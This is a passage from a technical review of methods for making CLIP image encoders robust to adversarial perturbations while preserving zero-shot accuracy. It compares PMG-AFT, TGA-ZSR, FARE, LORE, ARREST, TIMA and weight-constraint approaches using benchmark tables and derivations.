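PMG-AFT is less robust than TeCoA on TinyImageNet, the only one of the 16 datasets it was trained on, with a robust accuracy of 14.84% against 19.33%. It is more robust than TeCoA on nearly all the others. Wang and colleagues see this as a strength, because they think the model has specialised less in TinyImageNet and learned a more general kind of robustness. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 produced the same pattern. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy was 2.92 points below TeCoA's on CIFAR-100, but its mean over the 16 datasets was 4.71 points higher.

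This reading is plausible, but the drop could also mean that the extra terms interfere with learning to resist attacks. The CIFAR-100 run gives some support to the second explanation, because PMG-AFT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.15%, below both TeCoA's 69.53% and the original CLIP's 63.47%. Over all 16 datasets, PMG-AFT recovered only about 18% (arithmetic) of the clean accuracy TeCoA had lost, partly because TeCoA had lost just 4 points.

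### What each term contributes

The ablation separates the two explanations better. Wang and colleagues varied the weights α and β and otherwise kept the TinyImageNet set-up, again with PGD-10 at ε = 1/255:

| α (weight on frozen copy) | β (weight on clean image) | Mean clean (%) | Mean robust (%) | Robust on TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.99 | 26.96 | 19.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 58.28 | 28.44 | 6.64 |
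| 1 | 0.5 | 56.72 | 30.86 | 11.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.71 | 31.95 | 14.84 |
| 1 | 2 | 54.19 | 31.52 | 16.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 53.37 | 31.28 | 18.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 57.20 | 29.45 | 6.25 |

The frozen-copy term on its own added 11.29 points of clean accuracy, which works out to a recovered share of 87%, but only 1.48 points of robust accuracy. Robust accuracy fell on 7 of the 16 datasets, including ImageNet, Food101 and Flowers, and the mean would have fallen slightly without CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT. On TinyImageNet, robust accuracy fell sharply to 6.64% while clean accuracy rose to 61.13%, above the original CLIP's 56.03%. The model seems to have learned to classify TinyImageNet's clean images but little about resisting attacks on them, rather than to have fitted the dataset less.

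Adding $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ raised mean robust accuracy by another 3.51 points, about 70% of PMG-AFT's total robust gain, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.57 points. This term does not use the pretrained model and resembles a loss from 2019. Wang and colleagues say that it helps to maintain the generalisation of the original CLIP, but for clean accuracy, at least, it does the opposite.

There is no run with α = 0 and β = 1, which would show what $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ does alone. The closest available run, with α = 0.5, keeps almost all of the robustness gain, and its robust accuracy on TinyImageNet is nearly back to TeCoA's. I expect much of the robustness gain would remain without any frozen copy, but the two terms may work better together, and only the missing run could settle this.

 

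### A retest and later variants

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet again with both methods. They trained with a two-step PGD attack at ε = 1/255 and tested with PGD-100 at the same bound. PMG-AFT was still more robust than TeCoA, with mean robust accuracy over 16 datasets of 32.51% against 28.06%. Its advantage in mean clean accuracy was much smaller, at 46.60% against 45.81%. The original CLIP had 64.42%, so PMG-AFT recovered only about 4% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA lost (calculated from these figures), compared with the earlier 67%.

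The drop in robustness on the fine-tuning data did not reappear either. PMG-AFT reached 47.11% on TinyImageNet and TeCoA 37.57%, whereas PMG-AFT had earlier scored lower than TeCoA, which suggested that it overfit less. Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they used twice the learning rate of Wang and colleagues, who describe their training attack as two-step in one place and ten-step in another. Any of these differences might have affected the results. At a minimum, PMG-AFT's large gain in clean accuracy depends on training settings.

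Other work uses the frozen copy's predictions differently. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) compares the trained network's predictions on attacked images with the frozen copy's predictions on clean ones, so the network doesn't learn to copy predictions that the attack has corrupted. *AGFT* (2026) replaces the labels with the pretrained model's probabilities, so training no longer has to fit the labels and match the frozen copy at the same time. The paper reports better robust and clean accuracy than existing methods.

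Matching an unmodified CLIP's predictions can still reduce clean accuracy. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) uses a loss of the same form as $L_{\mathrm{general}}$, but takes the reference predictions from a second CLIP with a different architecture. The idea is that attacks made for one CLIP work less well on another, so matching the second's predictions can make the first more robust to them. Clean accuracy on other datasets fell sharply when a ViT-B/32 was trained with a ViT-B/16 as the reference. The reference was a good general model, but it was not the model that the trained network had started from.

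*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) criticizes matching predictions between clean and attacked images, as $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ does, because it ignores how certain the model should be. Attacks often make CLIP more confident as well as wrong. The paper instead treats CLIP's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. Parameters of (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) both give average probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the second set represents far more confidence. A divergence between the averages would be zero, while comparing the full distributions captures the difference in confidence. The paper reports better calibration with competitive robustness.

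### TGA-ZSR: matching where the evidence lies

Class probabilities do not show which part of an image supports the answer. In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) proposed preserving that information instead. Their method, TGA-ZSR, compares maps of the image regions that match the class text.

A ViT-B/32 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 49 square patches and computes a vector for each before pooling them into one embedding. TGA-ZSR takes the dot product of every patch vector with the embedding of the correct class text:

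$$A(x) = f_g(x)\, g(t)^{\top}$$

Here $f_g(x)$ holds the patch vectors and $g(t)$ is the text embedding. The 49 numbers form a 7 × 7 grid, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and normalises. For a photograph of a dog, the high values should lie on the dog. These maps measure the similarity between patches and a text and, despite their name, are not the attention weights inside the transformer.

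Yu and colleagues noticed that attacks move the high values in the attention map. In one example, CLIP misclassifies a standard poodle as swimming trunks after the attack, and the high values move from the dog to another object. In other examples, they move from an animal to the background. These examples do not establish that the shift causes the error, because an attack that lowers the image's similarity to the correct text could easily disturb the map as a side effect.

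The loss adds two distances between maps to the cross-entropy on attacked images:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \big\|A_{\mathrm{tar}}(x_a^i) - A_{\mathrm{ori}}(x^i)\big\|_2 + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \big\|A_{\mathrm{tar}}(x^i) - A_{\mathrm{ori}}(x^i)\big\|_2$$

$A_{\mathrm{tar}}$ is the map from the network being trained, and $A_{\mathrm{ori}}$ is the map from the frozen copy. The α term pulls the trained network's map for an attacked image towards the original CLIP's map for the clean image, to make the model robust. The β term pulls the trained network's map for the clean image towards the same reference, to protect clean accuracy. The frozen copy receives only clean images, so an attack cannot corrupt the reference, unlike in PMG-AFT. In the main experiments, α is 0.08 and β is 0.05.

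Yu and colleagues report these results, averaged over 16 datasets, for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and tested with PGD-100 at ε = 1/255. Comp-TGA is their 2026 extension of the method.

| Model | Mean clean (%) | Mean robust (%) | Clean on TinyImageNet (%) | Robust on TinyImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.42 | 4.90 | 57.26 | 0.88 |
| TeCoA | 45.81 | 28.06 | 63.97 | 37.57 |
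| PMG-AFT | 46.60 | 32.51 | 67.11 | 47.11 |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.44 | 42.09 | 75.72 | 63.95 |
| Comp-TGA | 55.44 | 44.46 | 76.07 | 69.22 |

TGA-ZSR's recovered share works out to about 57%, or 52% without TinyImageNet. TGA-ZSR has higher robust accuracy than TeCoA on every dataset, with gains of 31 points on CIFAR-10, 21 on Oxford Pets and 12 on Flowers, though the difference on PCAM is negligible. These gains are much larger and more even than PMG-AFT's, but they depend on the attack. Under AutoAttack at the same bound, TGA-ZSR's mean robust accuracy is 30.77%, about the same as PMG-AFT's 30.78%.

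TGA-ZSR's results also weaken the argument that low robustness on the fine-tuning data indicates good generalisation. Its robust accuracy is 26 points higher than TeCoA's on TinyImageNet, the fine-tuning dataset, and 13 points higher on average across the other 15 datasets. At least under PGD, a model can fit its fine-tuning data better and still transfer more robustness to other datasets.

Comp-TGA addresses a flaw in the reference itself. The original CLIP's maps sometimes highlight irrelevant regions, and a network trained to reproduce them learns those mistakes too. Yu and colleagues therefore compute a second map from a text such as "This is not a photo of a bear", which they expect to highlight the background. They invert it and multiply it with the first:

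$$A_{\mathrm{comp}}(x) = A(x) \odot \big(1 - A_{\mathrm{non}}(x)\big)$$

A patch now scores highly only if it matches the class text and does not match the negated text. This relies on the text encoder interpreting "not" correctly, although the two sentences are otherwise almost identical. Yu and colleagues show examples with bears, lobsters, eagles and penguins in which the combined map covers the animal better. Compared with TGA-ZSR, mean robust accuracy rose by 2.37 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.00. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new maps, because Comp-TGA also raises α and β to 0.10.

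## Keeping image embeddings close to the original ones

PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR both compare the new network with the frozen copy using class texts, so they protect only the information that distinguishes those classes. The image embedding is computed without any text, and every zero-shot classifier uses it, whatever its classes. LLaVA uses vectors from inside the same encoder. If fine-tuning leaves the embeddings of ordinary images unchanged, everything built on them should keep working, including future classifiers. Schlarmann and colleagues based their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), on this idea.

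### A loss without labels

FARE has two aims. The new encoder $\phi$ should give a clean image $x$ the embedding that the original encoder $\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}$ gave it, and it should give every permitted alteration $z$ of that image nearly the same embedding. One quantity covers both, the worst-case squared distance between the altered image's new embedding and the clean image's original one:

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

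The unaltered image is a permitted choice of $z$, so the clean shift $\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$ cannot exceed the loss. By the triangle inequality, no attack within the bound can move the fine-tuned model's embedding by more than $2\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{FARE}}}$. If the loss were zero, clean images would keep their original embeddings, and attacks within the bound would not change them.

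One training step goes as follows.

1. Pass the clean image through the frozen copy and keep the embedding as a target.
2. Run PGD on the pixels to push the new encoder's embedding as far from the target as possible.
3. Update the encoder to bring the attacked embedding back towards the target.

TeCoA pulls each image towards the text for its label, so it needs labelled images. FARE takes its target from the frozen copy, so it uses neither labels nor the text encoder and can train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues trained on ImageNet without its labels only to keep FARE comparable with TeCoA.

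The loss also penalizes changes in the embedding's length, which do not affect TeCoA's loss. In the two-dimensional cat example, the attack moved the embedding from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.8, 0.6), a squared distance of 0.128. Doubling the attacked vector to (1.6, 1.2) would leave TeCoA's loss at 1.10 but raise the squared distance to 1.256. The choice of distance matters little. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences, a ViT-B/32 trained at ε = 4/255 kept the same clean zero-shot accuracy, and its robust accuracies changed by at most half a percentage point.

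### What a small shift guarantees

Zero-shot classification uses cosines, and FARE controls distances. Theorem 3.1 of Schlarmann and colleagues connects the two. For any image $x$ and text $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2$$

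where $\phi_{\mathrm{FT}}$ is the fine-tuned encoder. The proof is short. Write $u$ for the original embedding and $\hat u$ for the new one. A cosine is a dot product of vectors scaled to length one, so the cosine with any text can change by no more than the distance between $u/\|u\|$ and $\hat u/\|\hat u\|$. Go from one scaled vector to the other in two steps, by way of $\hat u/\|u\|$. The first step has length $\|u-\hat u\|/\|u\|$. The second only stretches or shrinks $\hat u$, and its length is $\big|\|\hat u\|-\|u\|\big|/\|u\|$, which is no larger, because the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between them. Together they give $2\|u-\hat u\|/\|u\|$. Exchanging the roles of $u$ and $\hat u$ gives the other bound, and the smaller of the two holds.

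Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning shifts it by 1. The theorem then guarantees that its cosine with any text changes by at most 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. The true maximum is about half that, since a shift cannot change the length and the direction to the full extent at once. Still, 0.2 is large for CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured a mean cosine of only 0.285 between ImageNet images and their own class texts, so many answers could change within that bound. The theorem guarantees little about accuracy unless the shift is small compared with the embedding's length.

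It also bounds the change only where the shift is known to be small, and it gives no reason to expect a small shift on images unlike the fine-tuning data. On 500 ImageNet validation images, the mean squared shift of the clean embedding was 32.7 for FARE trained at 2/255 and 47.6 for FARE trained at 4/255, about a seventh and a sixth of the shifts for TeCoA trained at the same values. Under attack at 4/255, the squared distance from the original clean embedding was 103.9 for the 2/255 model and 81.9 for the 4/255 model, compared with 903.8 for the original CLIP. Training at 4/255 therefore moved clean embeddings further but kept attacked ones closer. However, these are all ImageNet photographs, the kind of image FARE was trained on.

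### Zero-shot results

Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ImageNet in 2024 with the same settings as their ViT-L/14 TeCoA encoders. They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset with two parts of AutoAttack, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy and Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio. The mean accuracies over 13 zero-shot datasets, in per cent, were:

| Encoder | Clean | Robust, ε = 2/255 | Robust, ε = 4/255 |
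|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE's recovered share works out to 53% at 2/255 and 37% at 4/255. When both methods were trained at 2/255, FARE was almost as robust as TeCoA at that bound but 6.5 points behind at 4/255. The pattern was the same for a ViT-B/32 trained at 1/255. FARE had 60.5% clean zero-shot accuracy, against 53.1% for TeCoA. The two were level under attack at 1/255 (38.0% and 38.2%), but FARE was behind at 2/255, with 20.1% against 26.6%.

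Training FARE at a larger bound remedies this weakness beyond the training bound. FARE trained at 4/255 beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 on all three averages, including clean accuracy.

Including PCAM in these averages favors FARE. PCAM has two classes, and FARE trained at 4/255 scores about 50% on it clean and under both attacks, as a model would if it nearly always gave the same answer. Without PCAM, FARE and TeCoA trained at 4/255 tie at about 31% under the 4/255 attack (calculated from the per-dataset scores). Under the same attack, FARE trained at 4/255 still beats TeCoA trained at 2/255, but excluding PCAM reduces its lead from 5.4 points to 3.1.

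FARE's gains in clean accuracy over TeCoA are largest on the fine-grained datasets that TeCoA damaged most. At 2/255, FARE scored 70.5% on Stanford Cars, 70.6% on Flowers and 26.7% on FGVC Aircraft, recovering roughly 70% of TeCoA's loss on each (our calculation). ImageNet's class list barely covers the distinctions these datasets test, so the result supports the view that training against a fixed list of classes causes much of the harm. FARE showed no gain on ImageNet itself, where it scored 74.2%, compared with 74.9% for the original model and 80.2% for TeCoA. Its ImageNet accuracy under attack at 2/255 was also 16 points lower than TeCoA's.

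FARE clearly fails on EuroSAT, where accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with training at 2/255 and to 18.3% at 4/255, slightly worse than with TeCoA in both cases. The theorem allows this. If training on ImageNet keeps embeddings close to the original ones only for images that resemble ImageNet, the embeddings of satellite images may move far. Schlarmann and colleagues did not measure the shift on EuroSAT, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

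### Swapping the encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Vision-language systems test the idea more directly, because their language models learned to read the original encoder's vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues put the FARE encoders into LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B as they had the TeCoA ones, again without retraining anything else. They averaged scores over two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets. The averages mix CIDEr scores with accuracies, so only the comparison between rows means anything:

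| Encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

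At a perturbation size of 2/255, FARE recovers about 65% of the clean score that TeCoA lost in LLaVA and 76% in OpenFlamingo (calculated), compared with 53% in zero-shot classification. With FARE, LLaVA scored 109.9 on COCO captions and 31.9% on TextVQA, which are 5.6 and 5.2 points below its scores with the original encoder (calculated).

LLaVA scores higher under attack with FARE than with TeCoA mostly because it scores higher on clean images. Under attack at 2/255, it keeps about 47% of its clean score with FARE trained at that bound and 46% with TeCoA (our calculation). The two encoders also resist targeted attacks about equally well. In these attacks, an attacker tries to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. Attacks of 10,000 steps at 2/255 succeeded on every image with the original encoder. They never succeeded with either encoder trained at 4/255,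 even when the attack bound was raised to 4/255.

With FARE, LLaVA also made fewer mistakes about which objects were in an image than with TeCoA. Its mean F1 score on POPE was 80.8 with FARE at 2/255, about midway between its scores with TeCoA and with the original encoder. But FARE still loses detail, especially at the larger bound. Given an unaltered photograph of a pizza, LLaVA mentions pepperoni and mushrooms when it uses the original encoder. When it uses the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it reports a can of Pepsi on the table, as it also does with the TeCoA encoder.

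The theory does not guarantee results this good, because FARE's loss covers only one output vector, the class token, while LLaVA uses the vectors of all the image patches from the second-last layer. The loss does not directly constrain those patch vectors. In early experiments, Schlarmann and colleagues included all the output vectors in the loss, but this used more memory and brought no improvement.

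### Damage early in training

FARE's loss is an upper bound on how far clean embeddings shift, but this bound is loose at the start of training because the loss is very large. The new encoder and the frozen copy initially produce identical embeddings for clean images, while the embeddings of attacked images lie far from their targets. An update that moves the attacked embeddings closer to their targets can therefore lower the loss even if it shifts the clean embeddings considerably.

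In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP with FARE's loss on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tracked clean accuracy during training. Accuracy fell abruptly in the early steps, most sharply at the largest perturbation bounds, 8/255 and 10/255. Clean embeddings also drifted further from the originals as the bound grew. They argue that a model disrupted this early may settle in a poor solution and never regain what it lost.

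An obvious fix is to add a penalty $\lambda\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$ on the clean shift, with a fixed weight λ. Khodabandeh and colleagues tried a range of weights at ε = 2/255 and found that each gain in robustness came with a large loss of clean accuracy. A fixed weight is the same for an image whose embedding has hardly moved as for one whose embedding has moved too far, and it stays the same throughout training.

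### LORE: a limit on each image

LORE (Lagrangian-optimized robust embeddings) keeps FARE's loss and sets a limit on how far each clean embedding may move:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

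for almost every $x$, where θ is the encoder's weights. The user chooses ρ. Because the limit scales with the embedding's own length, ρ = 0.01 allows a shift of 10% of that length and ρ = 0.1 allows about 32%.

Gradient descent cannot enforce such a limit directly, so LORE turns it into a price. The Lagrangian adds each image's excess over the limit to the loss, multiplied by a non-negative number $\lambda_\omega(x)$:

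$$\max_\omega \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi_\theta(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2-\rho\|\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

A small two-layer network with weights ω computes the multiplier from the image's original embedding. The encoder and this network then train in alternation.

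1. Run PGD on the batch to find the perturbations that move the embeddings furthest from their targets.
2. Update the encoder K times (five by default) to lower the attacked distance plus λ times the excess.
3. Update the small network once, in the opposite direction, so that λ rises for images over the limit and falls for images under it.

If an embedding has length 10 and ρ = 0.1, its squared shift may be at most 0.1 × 10² = 10. Suppose the clean embedding has moved by 4. Its squared shift is 16, which exceeds the limit by 6, so the third step raises λ and the next encoder updates pull the embedding more strongly toward the original. If it has moved by only 2, the excess is 4 − 10 = −6, so λ falls and the next updates give relatively more weight to robustness.

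A single multiplier shared by all images would limit only the average shift, so small shifts on some images could offset large ones on others. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that this simpler version gave similar clean accuracy but clearly lower robust accuracy. Even the full version enforces each image's limit only approximately. The Lagrangian would reproduce the constrained problem exactly if the set of possible encoders were convex, but for neural networks it is not. Still, in Khodabandeh and colleagues' plots for training at 4/255, the distances settle below the limit.

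If the limit holds, every cosine stays within $2\sqrt{\rho}$ of its original value, by the same argument as FARE's theorem. With ρ = 0.01 this bound is 0.2, as in the earlier example. But the main ViT-B/32 runs on ImageNet use ρ = 0.1 or 0.2, and at ρ = 0.1 the bound is 0.63, too loose to protect any zero-shot classification. LORE's practical value therefore has to come from steadier training, which needs to be shown experimentally.

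LORE's limit cannot lower the best attainable loss, because every encoder it permits is also available to FARE. If LORE is more robust, its training must have found either a better solution to nearly the same problem or one that works better on new images.

### How much LORE adds to FARE

Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with both methods and tested on 13 zero-shot datasets with the two Auto-PGD attacks Schlarmann and colleagues used. The original CLIP's mean clean accuracy was 64.0%.

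| Training ε | FARE, clean | LORE, clean | FARE, robust at 2/255 | LORE, robust at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| 2/255 | 54.1 | 57.0 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
| 4/255 | 44.7 | 50.2 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| 6/255 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 26.5 | 32.1 |
| 8/255 | 31.0 | 41.2 | 23.8 | 31.9 |
| 10/255 | 28.0 | 41.2 | 22.2 | 30.3 |

LORE is ahead on both measures at every bound, and its lead in clean accuracy grows from half a point to 13.2 points as the bound increases. This fits the account of early damage, which worsens with larger bounds. When tested on ImageNet-100, the dataset used for fine-tuning, a ViT-B/16 trained at 8/255 had 26.5% clean accuracy under FARE and 70.5% under LORE.

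LORE's lead at small bounds is less certain, because the FARE models in this comparison are weaker than the ones Schlarmann and colleagues trained. Their ViT-B/32 trained at 4/255 had 48.6% clean accuracy, 33.7% under attack at 2/255 and 21.9% at 4/255. Compared with that model, LORE's lead shrinks from 5.5, 4.9 and 4.3 points to 1.6, 1.3 and 0.6. Their FARE model trained at 1/255 matches LORE's 60.5% clean accuracy and trails it by less than a point under attack. The two groups' test set-ups were similar but not identical (the original CLIP scores 62.2% on ImageNet in one and 59.8% in the other), so differences this small could reverse if both methods were tested in the same way.

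The number of updates may explain part of the gap. Khodabandeh and colleagues trained both methods for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate, but LORE makes five encoder updates per batch and FARE's standard procedure makes one. Raising K from 1 to 3 or 5 improved LORE's clean and robust accuracy. LORE also often reached a given robust accuracy in fewer minutes than FARE, perhaps partly because its five updates share one compute-heavy run of PGD. Comparing LORE with FARE at an equal number of updates would separate the effect of the limit from that of longer training.

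The method also works without a text encoder. DINOv2 is a vision model that learns from images alone. Khodabandeh and colleagues fine-tuned its ViT-B/14 version on ImageNet at 8/255 with a fixed classification layer. LORE reached 80.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 48.5% under attack at 4/255, compared with 69.4% and 44.1% for FARE.

### An earlier threshold for ordinary classifiers

The comparison at the centre of FARE, between an attacked image's new vector and the clean image's original one, predates its use on CLIP. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, used it for image classifiers such as a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Their method, ARREST, first trains a classifier on clean images in the ordinary way, then fine-tunes it adversarially with the loss

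$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\big)$$

where $h$ is usually the network's second-last layer, $h_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the same layer in the frozen copy, and $d$ is a distance such as the angle between the two vectors. Unlike FARE, ARREST keeps the labels.

ARREST also limits how far each image's representation can move, as LORE later did, but it does so by changing the training input rather than adding a penalty. If a clean image's representation has moved further than a threshold τ from the original, ARREST replaces the attack on that image with random noise within the same bound. The network then trains on this nearly clean image until the representation moves back within the threshold. Raising τ favours robustness over clean accuracy. Using the clean image without noise did not work well.

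Suzuki and colleagues report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than earlier adversarial training methods achieved, and found that matching representations worked better for this purpose than matching outputs or attention maps. Their problem is narrower than CLIP's, however. The pretrained classifier learned from the same dataset that fine-tuning uses, so the method protects clean accuracy on a known task and has no wider knowledge to lose. (Researchers also put distance penalties on the features of networks that are already robust, where robustness itself is the thing to keep.)

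### TIMA: preserving similarities while moving classes apart

Keeping every embedding fixed prevents changes that might improve robustness. If the text embeddings of two classes are close together, a small perturbation to the image can change the predicted class. *TIMA* (Ma, Liu and Cheng, 2024) therefore moves different classes apart in both the text and image embeddings, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit the loss of pretrained knowledge.

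TIMA (text-image mutual awareness) also fine-tunes the text encoder, which TeCoA and FARE leave unchanged. One loss term spreads the class text embeddings apart by minimising the average of $1/(1+d^2)$ over pairs at distance $d$. A second term takes the original embedding of each clean image, computes class probabilities with the original text embeddings and with the new ones, and penalises the KL divergence between the two, so the ranking of classes for that image should stay much the same.

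For images, TIMA starts from TeCoA's loss and adds a margin meant to separate classes with similar meanings more strongly. The printed formula does the opposite, requiring the smallest margin over the most similar classes, so it may contain a misprint. Another KL term pulls the attacked image's probabilities towards those the frozen copy gives the clean image. TIMA therefore preserves similarities between images and texts while letting the embeddings themselves change.

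Ma and colleagues used TIMA to fine-tune a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at ε = 1/255. TIMA's mean clean accuracy over ten datasets was 64.37%, compared with 59.85% for TeCoA, 58.31% for PMG-AFT and 67.38% for the original CLIP. Under AutoAttack at the same bound, TIMA reached 44.54%, TeCoA 41.05% and PMG-AFT 42.44%. The averages include ImageNet and TinyImageNet, whose classes come from ImageNet, and TIMA's clean accuracy on both is well above the original model's. By calculation from the reported accuracies, TIMA recovers 60% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses over all ten datasets, but only about 40% over the other eight. On EuroSAT, TIMA scored 20.38%, below TeCoA's 26.29%. FARE also did worse than TeCoA on that dataset.

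Almost all of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the image-side terms. In models fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, adding only these terms to TeCoA raised mean clean accuracy from 54.55% to 58.97%, while adding only the text-side terms raised it to 54.74%. The full method reached 59.32%. The ablation does not separate the margin from the KL term, so the KL term, which resembles earlier prediction matching, could account for most of the gain.

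The same TinyImageNet models, trained at 1/255, were also tested against larger perturbations. Under PGD-10 at 4/255, TIMA had 23.16% robust accuracy and TeCoA had 9.15%. At 8/255, TIMA still had 22.64% and TeCoA had 7.87%. TIMA's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 11.89% at both bounds. Doubling the bound should reduce accuracy far more than this, so the attack was probably too weak to make use of the larger bound, and the true robust accuracies at 8/255 may be much lower.

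## Limiting how far or how many weights change

A penalty on predictions or embeddings constrains the network only on its training images, which may be why FARE did so badly on satellite photographs. A constraint on the weights does not depend on any images. An encoder with unchanged weights gives its original embedding for every image, so one whose weights have changed only a little should keep most of its abilities on any data.

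For small changes, this can be written down. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, then to a first approximation

$$\|\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_{\theta_0}(x)\| \approx \|J(x)(\theta-\theta_0)\| \le \|J(x)\|\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|$$

where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the embedding of image $x$ with respect to the weights. A smaller move tightens the bound for all images at once. But $J(x)$ differs from image to image, and where it is large the bound guarantees little.

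For larger changes, the distance the weights move can be a misleading measure of how much the network's function changes. A toy network with two weights and output $w_1 w_2 x$ shows this. Moving its weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), a distance of 2.8, leaves the function unchanged, while moving them from (1, 1) to (1, 0), a distance of only 1, makes the output zero for every input. The case for weight constraints therefore depends on distance being a better guide to lost knowledge in real networks than it is in this example.

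### Three ways to stay near the starting weights

L2-SP adds a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. In the form used by Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, the loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\theta_i-\theta_{\mathrm{pre},i}\big)^2$$

with $N$ the number of weights. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, whereas L2-SP pulls it towards where it started.

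Mixout, which Lee, Cho and Kang introduced for language models in 2019, uses chance instead of a penalty. At each training step it resets each weight to its pretrained value with probability $p$ and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde\theta_i = \frac{m_i\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre},i} + (1-m_i)\,\theta_i - p\,\theta_{\mathrm{pre},i}}{1-p}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a reset weight and 0 otherwise. The correction keeps the average of $\tilde\theta_i$ equal to $\theta_i$. The network has to perform well with a random part of its changes undone, which discourages it from relying on large ones.

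Linear interpolation leaves training alone and blends the two networks afterwards:

$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_{\mathrm{pretrained}} + a\,\theta_{\mathrm{tuned}}$$

At $a = 0$ this is the pretrained model and at $a = 1$ the fine-tuned one.

Suppose a model has two weights, (2, −1) after pretraining and (3, 1) after fine-tuning, so they moved by 1 and 2. The average squared distance is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and L2-SP adds λ times that to the loss. The gradient of this penalty pulls the second weight back twice as hard as the first. If a Mixout step with $p = 0.5$ resets the first weight and keeps the second, it doubles the second weight's displacement from 2 to 4 to make up for the steps in which that displacement is zero, so the network runs with (2, 3). Interpolation with $a = 0.5$ gives (2.5, 0), which halves the distance from the pretrained weights.

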